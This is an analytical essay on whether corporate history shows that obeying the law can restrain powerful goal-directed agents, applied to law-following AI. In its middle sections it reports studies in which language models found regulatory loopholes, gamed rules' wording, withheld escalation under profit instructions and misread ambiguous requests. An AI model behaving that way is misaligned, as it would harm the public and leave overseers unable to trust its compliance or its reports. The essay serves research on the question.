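# What Law-Abiding Corporations Show About Law as a Limit on Behavior

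## What corporations are said to show about obeying the law

Corporations pursue goals, usually profit, with more money, skill and patience than any one person has, and governments control them mainly through law. This combination interests people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Several legal scholars want AI systems that obey the law, partly to protect against the damage such systems could do. How much protection this would give depends on how a powerful agent acts when the law is the main limit on its behavior, and corporations have a long record of acting under that condition.

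Critics of relying on law draw an argument from the record. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A corporation pursues profit.
2. Law is the main limit on how it does so.
3. Some corporations did great harm while they complied with the laws in force.
4. So obeying the law does not stop a capable, goal-directed organization from doing great harm.
5. A capable AI system that pursues a goal, and whose main limit is law, resembles such a corporation in the ways that matter.
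6. So an AI system of that kind could also do great harm without breaking any law.

The conclusion is only about what could happen, so even one clear case of a corporation doing grave harm lawfully would be strong evidence for it. Judging how often such harm would happen would also require knowing how much damage the law prevented, and prevented damage leaves few records.

The argument can be challenged on two points that don't depend on AI. First, law is not the only limit on a company, because customers leave, employees object, and some managers have scruples. Second, a company that did great harm may have broken the law, in which case its example is evidence of weak enforcement and gives no reason to distrust obedience. The best-known cases are tobacco, leaded gasoline, PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals), opioids, social media and the 2008 financial crisis. In several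 of them, the legal and illegal conduct are hard to separate.

### Evidence for both sides

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, presents much of the critics' case. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might comply with existing law and still produce "socially noxious outcomes". His example is a population of perhaps billions of agents making rapid small decisions that are individually harmless but destructive in total. Kolt grants that the worry is old. Law has had to deal for centuries with corporations and governments, whose powers also exceed any person's, and he calls its track record with them "mixed". He adds that legal recognition of the corporation produced entities strong enough to shape the law to serve their own ends.

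Defenders of law-abiding AI also cite corporations. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat corporations as a precedent because they are artificial actors that the law already makes law-abiding by design, at least to some extent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes housing AI agents in corporation-like entities, "A-corps", so that the legal incentives that work on companies would also work on the agents. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey of research on building AI systems that comply with the law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues cite law's record of governing multinational corporations as one reason for optimism about very capable AI.

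Noam Kolt, who calls the record mixed, is also that survey's lead author. The two positions are consistent because corporations can show both that law is able to bind an artificial agent and that a bound agent still does damage. Defenders mostly care about the first point and critics about the second.

### What law-following AI means

O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI as one that is loyal to its principal (the person or organization it works for) only within the bounds of the law. Its designers build it to refuse illegal actions even when the principal orders them or would profit from them. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves the principal and the risk is worth taking. A henchman can look law-abiding for long stretches. Their example is a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws because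 the minutes he might save by breaking them aren't worth the risk of a police stop.

The two differ in the source of the restraint. Lawrence Lessig, a scholar of internet law, listed four constraints on behavior: markets, laws, norms and architecture. By architecture he meant the design of the thing itself, as when a speed bump slows a car without the threat of a ticket. *Law-Following AI* applies the idea to AI agents. Legal limits would be built into the agent's design, so its obedience would no longer depend on the odds of getting caught.

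Despite its name, the proposal would have AI agents obey only some laws. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which ones, but they give central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which covers civil wrongs for which injured people can sue) much higher priority than niche areas. They would let an agent sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal. They think the case for the proposal is strongest in high-stakes settings, above all where AI agents exercise government power.

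O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) claim much less about private users. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, they say they have no strong opinion on how to regulate agents in private hands. They think law-following agents are obviously preferable, but that ordinary law enforcement and civil suits can probably provide a significant guardrail against the rest. The corporate record bears most directly on private, commercial uses of AI, which are the uses they take the weakest position on.

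These scholars also do not present law as a full code of conduct. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan write that nobody thinks it is a complete guide to moral behavior. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, "necessary, but not sufficient", because law does not address many important questions and contains only a small part of what a community values. *Law*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, similarly describes law as a promising baseline with gaps that an AI could exploit.

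One paper makes a stronger claim, basing its case for law on an "essential equivalence between ethics and law", according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Serious harm that corporations cause lawfully would be direct evidence against that equivalence.

Boeglin (2026) offers a subtler defense in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. He concedes that law forbids some actions without always giving clear rules for choosing among the rest. He thinks this would be a forceful objection if AI systems acted independently, but he expects nearly all of them to act as agents of a person or company, and there is extensive law on how agents should behave. The corporate cases cast doubt on this reply because corporations also act through agents. When an employee faithfully carried out a lawful but harmful business plan, the fault lay in the plan, since the employee was serving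 the principal largely as agency law requires.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that law is a minimum, but they can still disagree about how high that minimum is. Anyone who treats law as a behavioral floor is claiming that it already rules out the worst conduct, a factual claim that can be tested against the history of corporations.

### Basic terms

The law treats a corporation, such as a chemical company with a plant on a river, as a person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company owes more than it can pay, they lose only what they invested. The people harmed by the company bear any damage that its assets can't cover.

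Waste from the plant kills fish, and the fishermen downstream bear the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Because the firm does not pay this cost, a manager who looks only at the company's accounts has no reason to reduce the waste.

Law can supply the reason at two points. Regulation applies before any harm occurs, as when the plant needs a permit that caps its waste. Liability applies afterward, when a court orders the company to pay damages or a penalty. Many activities are subject to both. Drivers, to use an example from *Law-Following AI*, need a license before they set out and can be sued after a crash.

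A regulator can cap only what somebody already suspects is dangerous. Liability works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to its source, which can be difficult, and if the defendant has enough money left to pay.

Three kinds of legal claim come up repeatedly in the corporate cases. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, such as leaving the waste in a tank the plant manager knows is leaking. Fraud is a knowingly false statement made to get others to rely on it, when that reliance harms them, as when the company sells the waste to farmers as safe fertilizer although its own tests found poison. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as health or the use of a river, and the plaintiff is often a government.

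None of these claims depends on a list of banned substances, which makes them flexible but also makes compliance harder to check. Lawyers distinguish rules, which have clear triggers, such as "no more than ten kilograms a day", from standards, which somebody has to interpret, such as "reasonable care". A company can sincerely believe that it is meeting a standard until a court decides otherwise.

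### Sorting harm by its legal status

Because "they did it legally" can mean several things, each piece of harmful conduct needs a place in one of four groups:

- Lawful then and now. The plant discharges waste within the limits of its permit, the permit still allows it, and the fish still die.
- Lawful then and later banned. The plant discharges a chemical that no law restricts, and ten years later a regulator prohibits it.
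- Disputed and later held unlawful. The company insists that its discharges are reasonable, its neighbors call them a nuisance, and years afterwards a court sides with the neighbors.
- Unlawful but undetected or lightly punished. The plant dumps more than its permit allows, at night, and either nobody finds out or the fine comes to less than proper disposal would have cost.

The sorting applies to particular conduct at a particular date, so one company can easily have entries in all four groups. A settlement, in which a company pays and no court rules on whether it broke the law, does not determine which group the conduct belongs in.

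Lawful harm is serious damage to others from conduct that broke no law in force at the time, whether the conduct stayed legal or was banned later. This part of the record counts directly against a truly law-abiding agent, because such an agent could have done all of it. A later ban shows that lawmakers can learn from such harm, but it does nothing for the people harmed in the meantime, and a faster agent could do more harm in the same interval. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate this problem. They expect law-following agents to have strong incentives to find legal routes to their goals, including gaps that lawmakers would want to close if they knew about them.

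The night-time dumping is different, because an agent that really obeyed the law would not have done it, however small the fine. Cases like this one are evidence about henchmen, and about companies that treat a penalty as a price. They still matter for AI. *Law-Following AI* warns that AI agents will not reliably follow the law by default, since current training methods often fail to instill the limits that developers intend, so an attempt to build a law-abiding agent could produce a henchman. The proposal is also narrow. If designers hold an agent only to a core set of laws, it might still be free to breach some obscure disposal regulation.

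The hard case is conduct whose legality is disputed. After a court rules against the company, the conduct looks like plain lawbreaking, which a law-abiding agent would have avoided. But the company may have had a respectable legal argument when it acted, and an agent that acts in good faith on such arguments might have done the same.

A procedure that O'Keefe sketched in 2022 and Boeglin reproduces illustrates the difficulty. If an act is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it. If the act is only "maybe-illegal", the agent gives all the relevant information, without slanting it, to a human or AI legal counselor. It gets an opinion on the expected legal consequences, weighs them against the benefit to the person it serves, and decides. In all other cases it goes ahead. A company with honest managers and good lawyers already handles maybe-illegal acts in roughly this way.

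By 2025 O'Keefe and his coauthors were treating it as an open question how an agent should determine what the law requires. An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but that might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but courts are unlikely ever to consider many legal rules, especially those that bind governments. O'Keefe and his coauthors also want a way to tell a good-faith interpretation from a rationalization.

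Some evidence suggests that a profit goal encourages rationalization. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that language models whose standing instructions tell them to maximize profitability treat ambiguous safety and compliance signals more permissively. They accept expert reassurances that they would otherwise question, rate problems as less severe, and hold back recommendations to alert someone higher up. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety produced no comparable shift. A system built to follow the law might resist rationalization better than these models did, but it would face the same ambiguous signals.

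O'Keefe and colleagues place a condition on prediction that helps sort the disputed cases. An agent that forecasts a court's decision must not count on bribing the judge or illegally hiding evidence. For a company, this means asking what a court would have decided at the time if it had seen the company's internal documents. If the company's legal position was safe only because those documents were hidden, a law-following agent should have refused, and the case is weak evidence against obedience to law. If a fully informed court could have ruled either way, the agent might well have gone ahead, and at least part of the harm should be attributed to the law.

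## Why a profit-maximizing firm operates close to the legal limit

Lawful harm requires a gap in the law, and a company with no interest in harming anyone might not exploit one. In *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), the philosopher Travis LaCroix and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argue that a profit maximizer usually will. They claim that a firm governed by explicit rules will tend to settle exactly on the border of what is legal. Their argument comes from the mathematics of optimization, which a small invented example can introduce.

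### A firm with one choice

The manager of the chemical plant on the river chooses how many tonnes of solvent, x, the plant uses each week. Each extra tonne earns less than the one before, because the plant has to cut its prices to sell more. Weekly profit is 100x − x². The solvent also reaches the river, where it does damage of x² to the people downstream, measured in the same currency as profit.

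An optimization problem has a quantity to maximize, variables that the decision-maker can set, and usually constraints on those variables. Here the quantity is profit, the variable is x, and there are no constraints yet. The manager adds solvent as long as a little more raises profit. Profit rises at a rate of 100 − 2x, which falls to zero at x = 50. At that point, profit and harm are both 2,500. The harm is an externality, so it doesn't affect the manager's choice.

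Now the government caps x at 30. The manager would still prefer 50, but the most profitable legal choice is 30, with a profit of 2,100 and harm of 900. The cap costs the firm 400 and reduces the harm to people downstream by 1,600.

This cap is a binding constraint, meaning that it changes what the optimizer does and that removing it would raise the optimizer's score. Its shadow price is what the optimizer would gain if the limit were one unit looser. One more permitted tonne would raise profit from 2,100 to 2,139, a gain of 39. Economists usually quote the rate of gain at the limit, which is 100 − 2 × 30 = 40. The figures differ because each extra bit of solvent adds a little less profit than the bit before.

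*Law-Following AI* describes the same effect when it calls every built-in legal constraint "a tax on the principal's goals", and it predicts a healthy demand for AI henchmen as a result. However, a constraint is a tax only when it rules out something the principal would otherwise have chosen.

### The boundary argument

LaCroix and Bengio start from linear programming, which is optimization where the objective and the limits are all straight-line functions. If each additional tonne earns as much as the one before, a firm has no reason to stop before it reaches a limit. A standard theorem shows that if profit can't grow forever, there is a best solution at a corner of the permitted region.

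For real companies, they offer a thought experiment about a corporation that already makes as much profit as the law allows. If it could make more without some of the rules, they conclude, its best legal plan lay on the border of at least one rule. They regard lobbying by large corporations to loosen regulations as strong evidence that such corporations could make more.

Operating at the legal limit is not a problem if the limit is set correctly. In the example, profit minus harm is highest at x = 25, so a firm operating at a cap of 25 does what a sensible lawmaker intended. But this result depends on the lawmaker setting the cap accurately. If the cap is too high, a manager with scruples might still stop at 25, while a profit-maximizing firm will use all of the excess the law permits.

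### A substitute the law does not cover

Lawmakers can also overlook a variable. Suppose a second solvent, y, does the same job at a slightly higher price, and no law covers it. Using it causes damage of 5y². Before the cap, the plant did not use y because x was cheaper.

With the cap in force, the manager keeps x at 30 and adds 20 tonnes of y, which brings the total back to about 50. Profit returns to just under 2,500. The harm is 900 from x and 5 × 20² = 2,000 from y, for a total of 2,900. The firm complies fully with the law, but the plant now does more harm than the 2,500 it did without the law.

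Real chemical companies have made substitutions like this, but the problem isn't limited to chemicals. LaCroix and Bengio argue that the more kinds of action an organization can take, the more rules are needed to approximate a principle such as "do no harm", and that the number of rules may grow exponentially. They take the exponential rate from a result about neural networks, where the number of simple rules needed to describe a network can grow exponentially with its size. Nobody has shown that harm has the same structure, so the exponential rate is a guess. It does seem right that more kinds of action require more rules, since each new solvent needs its own cap.

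In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this behavior in language models. They built 72 simulated regulatory settings, 32 of them from real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. They removed the amendments, gave a model the original rules and a scoring formula, and trained it to score well without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule against it, and any plan that broke an added rule scored zero.

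The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. In longer runs, some of its later plans complied with the wording of the new rules but kept the mechanism those rules were meant to stop. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring formula by up to 20 delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes.

Training contributed less to this result than one might assume from the headline number. Sampling the untrained model many times turned up 54% of the loopholes, all of which were already public knowledge. Some of the plans were closer to evasion than to compliance. A plan for cheap air travel advised passengers to keep their frequent-flyer accounts away from irregular bookings, which helps only if the airline is looking for such bookings. Liu and colleagues present the work as evidence of a mechanism, since the settings are simulations and another language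 model did the scoring.

### Where the argument fails

Raising the cap to 60 tonnes would have no effect, because the plant would lose money on the 51st tonne and so would stay at 50. LaCroix and Bengio concede that the best solution can lie inside the legal region when a problem is non-convex, which roughly means that it can have several separate peaks. The plant shows that this can also happen with a single smooth peak. Most laws, like the cap of 60, don't limit most firms' profits, just as the law against arson doesn't limit a bakery's. The boundary argument supports only the conclusion that some law probably binds, and how worrying that is depends on which law.

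The thought experiment can also mislead. Suppose a firm would make money with a small plant, lose money with a medium one, and make the most with a huge one, but the law forbids anything larger than medium. The law binds, because repealing it would raise the firm's profit. Yet the firm runs a small plant, far below the limit, and would gain nothing from permission to build slightly above it. A firm may therefore lobby against a law that costs it money even though it operates far from the limit.

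Real firms also optimize imperfectly. The manager may never have heard of y, or may stay at 28 tonnes because the tanks come in that size. This slack protects people by accident, and a more capable optimizer would leave less of it. Imperfect optimization can also do damage, since a carelessly run plant may exceed the cap unintentionally.

Finally, firms often don't know where the limit is. Suppose a ban on "unreasonable" use replaces the cap, and a court will eventually draw the line somewhere between 20 and 40 tonnes, with every point equally likely. If a firm found to be over the line must pay 1,000, the uncertainty makes it careful, and its most profitable choice is 25, five tonnes below the average line. If it must pay only 400, the uncertainty doesn't make it careful, and its most profitable choice is 50, beyond any line the court might draw.

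### Law as a constraint and law as a price

The firm that uses 50 tonnes and pays the 400 treats the law as a price. A firm that treats the law as a hard constraint rules out illegal options before it compares profits, so it won't choose one however profitable it is.

A firm obeying a cap and a firm paying a fee can look identical from outside. If a fee of 40 per tonne replaces the cap of 30 tonnes, the manager will still choose 30, because any further tonne would add less profit than the fee. The fee that leads to the same choice as the cap is called the shadow price. But the firms can respond differently when circumstances change. If demand rises and profit before the fee becomes 140x − x², the capped firm stays at 30 tonnes, while the firm paying the fee moves to 50 and does 2,500 of harm.

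A price isn't always the weaker tool. Liability roughly aims to charge a firm for the damage itself, and such a charge would cover the second solvent even if no lawmaker had heard of it. But the charge would have to be set correctly and collected, and a firm's expected penalty is often much smaller than the harm.

The classic example of someone who treats law as a price is the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes argued that anyone who wants to understand the law and nothing else should look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares only about the material consequences of what he does. To him, a fine is no different from a tax of the same size, and a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that he will pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes offered this as a method for studying law and asked his audience not to mistake it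 for cynicism. *Law-Following AI* uses the bad man as its model for the AI henchman.

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, objected that this picture leaves out everyone who takes the rule itself as a reason to act. He called their attitude the internal point of view. Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that people who hold it intend to follow the rule, criticize those who break it, and accept such criticism as fair. They need not think the rule is morally good, so even a judge who applies the law just to collect a salary can hold it.

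An agent built this way would keep to the cap however much profit was at stake. Kolt suggests that it might also respect the spirit of a law, not just its letter. Kolt and colleagues list the internal point of view as one possible remedy for AI systems that obey a rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

Hart's idea, as Shapiro describes it, doesn't guarantee this. A manager could sincerely accept the cap on x, reprimand a colleague for exceeding it, and still order 20 tonnes of y. No one yet knows how to build even an agent like this manager. Kolt points out that developers would have to distinguish an agent committed to the law from one that merely behaves lawfully, and that AI agents tend to game the measurements people apply to them.

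### Holtman's compliance officer

*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes a simple design for a law-abiding maximizer. The design starts with a pure reward maximizer, which lists its available actions, predicts the reward from each, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Holtman compares this maximizer to a company that cares only about profit. He then adds software modeled on a company's legal compliance officer.

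The system works in this order:

1. It draws up a long list of possible actions, such as all the advertisements it could show a particular user.
2. The compliance module looks at each action and its context and deletes the illegal ones, such as a gambling advertisement aimed at a minor where the law forbids it.
3. Another module estimates the profit from each remaining action.
4. The system takes the most profitable one.

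Holtman suggests using an expert system for the second step, an unfashionable technology from the 1980s that applies hand-written rules. The company's lawyers would identify the relevant laws, and programmers would translate them into code. He says companies routinely deploy systems with this structure.

This is a pure case of law as a hard constraint. The module deletes illegal actions before anything calculates their profit, so the system never begins to reason as a henchman would. But the remaining calculation doesn't include harm, so if the system ran the river plant, it would choose 30 tonnes of x and 20 of y. The module also has to classify each action as legal or illegal, so it can't mark one as possibly illegal. Holtman presents the filter as an improvement on pure reward maximization, but he warns that if a company's business model is at odds with human needs, its AI will hardly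 be better.

Bruce Schneier, a computer security researcher whom Kolt quotes, imagined a much more powerful profit maximizer: an AI given all the world's financial information and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expected it to find all kinds of new loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice.

### Precise rules or broad principles

LaCroix and Bengio propose relying less on precise rules and more on broad principles that people interpret. A ban on "unreasonable damage to the river" would cover the second solvent from the day it went on sale, and a firm would find it harder to identify the exact legal limit. In one of their Canadian examples, a driver on a highway with a limit of 100 km/h might accept being stopped at 115 but resent it at 102, because everyone understands the purpose of the limit. In another, Canadian accounting standards rest on principles, so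 accountants have room to record the substance of a transaction as well as its form, while American standards are closer to a set of detailed rules. LaCroix and Bengio don't show that Canadian accounts are more honest as a result.

Their main evidence is an analogy with AI, where systems that learn from examples have overtaken systems built from hand-written rules. Their main example is Google's translation service, which improved dramatically when it adopted deep learning. But the older version was also statistical, so the comparison is little evidence about rules. Learning systems also train on enormous numbers of examples, while a court may see only a handful of relevant cases, years after the events. Human judgment can also be manipulated. Liu and colleagues note that models trained on people's approval learn to flatter them.

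The remedy makes the law less predictable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), like other legal work on technology, relies on an analysis by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. As the paper quotes him, rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must settle their content in advance, while standards cost more to predict and apply. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), carmakers have preferred a rule requiring airbags or shoulder restraints to a duty to make cars "reasonably safe". They can check what the rule requires before they build anything. LaCroix and Bengio grant that clear rules make officials' decisions more consistent and less open to corruption.

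An optimizer can also exploit vague wording. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) reports that when models' instructions conflicted with a user's wishes, the models selectively misread the user's ambiguous requests to favor those instructions. A firm could similarly misread "unreasonable damage" in its own favor. The principle restrains the firm only if the eventual judge is well informed and the firm has reason to care about the verdict.

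Bengio has since made the opposite complaint. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that laws are too imprecise, so corporations find ways to act "immorally but legally". It compares this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting flaws in its scoring rule. The two complaints are compatible if the underlying fault is a mismatch between what a law prohibits and what it is for. Lawmakers can leave that mismatch in place with precise or imprecise wording.

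Criminal law has the least room for vagueness as a remedy. The void-for-vagueness doctrine, discussed in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires legal rules to be clear enough to guide behavior and prevent arbitrary enforcement. Defendants invoke it most often in criminal cases. The core of criminal law is also among the first laws that O'Keefe and his coauthors want AI agents to obey.

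## What corporate law asks managers to do

The boundary argument assumes a firm that wants profit and has no limit except law. Managers of real firms also answer to corporate law, which in the United States comes mostly from the state where a company incorporates, most often Delaware for large companies. The prevailing norm is shareholder primacy, the view that managers should run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. Courts don't enforce a duty to earn every dollar a company lawfully can, though many people think shareholder primacy imposes one.

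### Friedman's conditions

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the best-known defense of shareholder primacy, *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He described a corporate executive as an employee of the company's owners, who will generally want as much profit as they can get within "the basic rules of the society", including both law and "ethical custom". He ended the essay by quoting his earlier book, where he wrote that business should increase its profits so long as it stays within the rules of the game, meaning "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Summaries tend to keep the essay's headline, that business has a responsibility to increase its profits, and drop the conditions. Elrick and Thies point out that the headline's exact wording appears nowhere else in his writings.

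With the conditions restored, Friedman's executive faces more limits than a firm bound only by law. An advertisement can deceive people without meeting the legal test for fraud, and custom may condemn something that no statute mentions. But Friedman never defines ethical custom, and it plays little part in his examples. He objects to an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require. By that test, the manager of the river plant should use the second, unregulated solvent unless custom forbids it.

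Friedman's main argument is about authority. An executive who spends company money on a social goal is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the revenue, though nobody elected him and he probably knows little about the problem. Some people object that certain problems can't wait for politics. Friedman replies that they have failed to persuade a majority and want to win by undemocratic means. That answer is fair when the public knows about the problem, but weak when only the company does. If a plant's private tests show that a new solvent kills fish, the public has not yet had a chance to vote on the matter.

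### What courts enforce

The case usually cited for a duty to maximize profit is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, decided in Michigan in 1919. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, had stopped paying special dividends despite a huge surplus. He said he wanted to cut the price of his cars, employ more men and spread the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford's expansion plans, saying that judges are not business experts. The legal scholar Lynn Stout later argued that the court's statement about profit was unnecessary to the result, and that the case was about a majority owner mistreating a minority.

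*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is stronger authority because it comes from Delaware and is recent. Craigslist's founder and its chief executive together controlled the company and ran it largely as a free public service. To keep the minority owner eBay from ever changing that, they adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to buy more shares. Chancellor William Chandler struck down the pill but did not order Craigslist to charge for its listings. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders and can't use such a defense to avoid doing so forever.

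Courts rarely go even that far, because of the business judgment rule. A court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff overcomes that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise or profitable. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder complained that the Chicago Cubs were losing money because their president refused to install lights for night games, partly out of concern for the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the suit, noting that a declining neighborhood could hurt attendance. The rule also protects directors who remove a profitable manager. In April 2026 a Delaware court upheld the removal of the long-serving and very successful chief executive of the supermarket chain Market Basket. Mondaq reports that the court let directors act on credible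 risks before any harm had occurred.

The one clear exception comes from the 1986 *Revlon* decision, which requires directors who have decided to sell a company for cash to seek the best price. Otherwise, managers lose in court mainly when they announce, as Ford and the Craigslist directors more or less did, that shareholders' returns do not matter. A shareholder's suit against the river plant's manager would almost certainly fail if she declined to use the second solvent and mentioned good relations with the town, and the law would protect her equally if she used it.

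### The duty to keep the company lawful

Corporate law is stricter about illegal acts. Delaware lets people form a corporation only for lawful business, and its courts don't count breaking the law for a company as loyalty to it. The fullest statement of this principle came in a case that followed a mine explosion that killed 29 people in West Virginia in April 2010.

After the accident at Massey Energy's mine, federal inspectors found that almost 79% of the dust samples they took there did not comply with regulations. The year before, they had ordered miners withdrawn from parts of the mine 48 times for repeated serious violations, nearly 19 times the national rate. The company had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over mine safety and had fired a whistleblower. Shareholders sued the directors, and in *Massey Energy Company* (2011), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware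 law does not charter law breakers". He held that a manager who knowingly makes a company seek profit by breaking the law is disloyal to it, even if the violation is profitable. Managers can lobby to change a law they dislike, but they must try in good faith to comply with it until it changes.

Directors must also watch for violations by others in the company. This is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Under the test as the Delaware Supreme Court restated it in 2006, directors are liable if they completely failed to set up any system for reporting problems, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, the plaintiff must prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The judge who created the claim said it was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

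Strine thought the Massey shareholders' allegations were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but he declined to block Massey's merger with another coal company, Alpha. The shareholders lost their shares in the merger, and with them the right to sue on Massey's behalf. In 2017 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim for that reason, though it found the claim otherwise viable (*In re Massey Energy*). Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had left with about $12 million in severance. A federal jury later convicted him of conspiring to violate safety standards, and he went to prison for a year.

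Any damages would have gone to the company anyway. As Strine noted, mine safety laws exist to protect miners, and shareholders' suits were at best a way for Massey to recover some of its own losses. Corporate law does require managers to obey the law, but it gives the people this duty would help most no way to enforce it.

Most of Massey's conduct was unlawful, and authorities punished it lightly or late, so it shows the weakness of enforcement more than the weakness of obedience as a limit on behavior. But Massey also used a legal tactic, appealing citations. In 2009 it appealed 34% of its alleged violations, compared with an industry average of 27%. Federal officials observed that mines with bad records could use mass appeals to avoid a status that would have brought closer scrutiny.

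More recent cases show that oversight claims must still meet a high standard. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed hundreds of people, the company's board created a safety committee, among other reforms. A suit against the directors survived dismissal and, as *Duty of Oversight* (2026) recounts, ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. The Court of Chancery dismissed the new suit on August 13, 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that a warning sign counts only if it clearly signals illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors consciously ignored it, and it closely relates to the harm that followed. Lawful harm to outsiders that doesn't threaten the company would not meet the first condition.

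Some claims do go forward. The 2019 ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which arose from three deaths linked to Blue Bell ice cream, made oversight suits easier to bring. The case became the first *Caremark* case to reach trial, and the trial ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although the court had reacted with some skepticism to their testimony about how the company tracked warning signs.

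### The case for breaking rules when it pays

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two leading scholars of law and economics, argued in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982) that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulations just because they exist. In their view, the penalty for breaking a rule measures how much the legislature wants firms to sacrifice to follow it. If a firm would gain more from a violation than it would pay in penalties, managers "not only may but also should" commit it. Their argument excluded laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. On economic regulation, their ideal manager resembles the henchman described in *Law-Following AI*.

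The view is most plausible for minor rules. A delivery company whose vans double-park and get tickets all day is breaking the law as a matter of policy, but hardly anyone thinks its directors are betraying the shareholders. If companies treated every parking rule as absolute, parcels would arrive late and the city might be worse off.

The view misstates Delaware law. Strine dismissed a related academic argument, that a manager can loyally make a company break the law, because it leaves out the terms on which the state grants charters. Reading penalties as prices is also a problem. The legal economist Robert Cooter, in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), distinguished a price, which is payment for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A legislature that wants to sell permission to pollute can charge a fee, so when it prohibits pollution instead,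 it presumably wants the pollution to stop. Cynthia Williams, in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (1998), objected on democratic grounds to firms treating compliance as optional. Even if a penalty did match the value of obedience, firms that often escape detection would pay much less than that on average.

These replies are more convincing for serious prohibitions than for the delivery vans' parking violations. Strine's principle has no stated exception for trivial offenses, so it seems to cover those violations too, though in practice shareholders don't sue over parking tickets.

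### Delaware and Texas by December 2026

States compete for incorporations, and most of the recent changes favor managers. A 2025 Delaware law, SB 21, protects deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from challenge if independent directors or the other shareholders properly approve them. The state's supreme court upheld the law on February 27, 2026. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects the ruling to worries about companies leaving the state. Further amendments took effect on August 1, 2026. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes three narrow changes, none to the sections that limit a corporation to lawful business.

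Delaware's courts still intervene when insiders seem to be serving themselves. In autumn 2026, the Court of Chancery stopped the internet company Cloudflare from restructuring its shares to preserve its founders' control, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. The court has since allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal. Like SB 21, this dispute is about who controls a company and profits from it, and doesn't involve people outside the company.

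Texas has gone further. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business Organizations Code*, as amended in May 2025, courts presume that directors of listed companies act in good faith and "in obedience to the law". A shareholder must rebut this presumption and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Shareholders can therefore still sue over deliberate lawbreaking, but not over careless lawbreaking. Eligible companies can also require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of the shares, before suing on the company's behalf, according to *Texas Senate Bill 29*. At a company worth $100 billion, that stake could be $3 billion.

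The same code permits directors to promote social, charitable or environmental purposes even if the company's charter mentions none. Texas directors have little to fear from shareholders whether they give up profit for the public's sake or lawfully pursue profit at the public's expense.

### Alternatives to shareholder primacy

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, tried to state a moderate position in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994), which courts may consult but need not follow. Section 2.01 makes profit and shareholder gain the corporation's objective, with three qualifications. Even when it costs money, a corporation must obey the law to the same extent as a person would. It may also take account of ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business, and devote a reasonable amount of resources to public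 welfare and charity, even at a cost. Only obeying the law is an obligation, so a firm could comply with the whole section while doing any amount of lawful harm.

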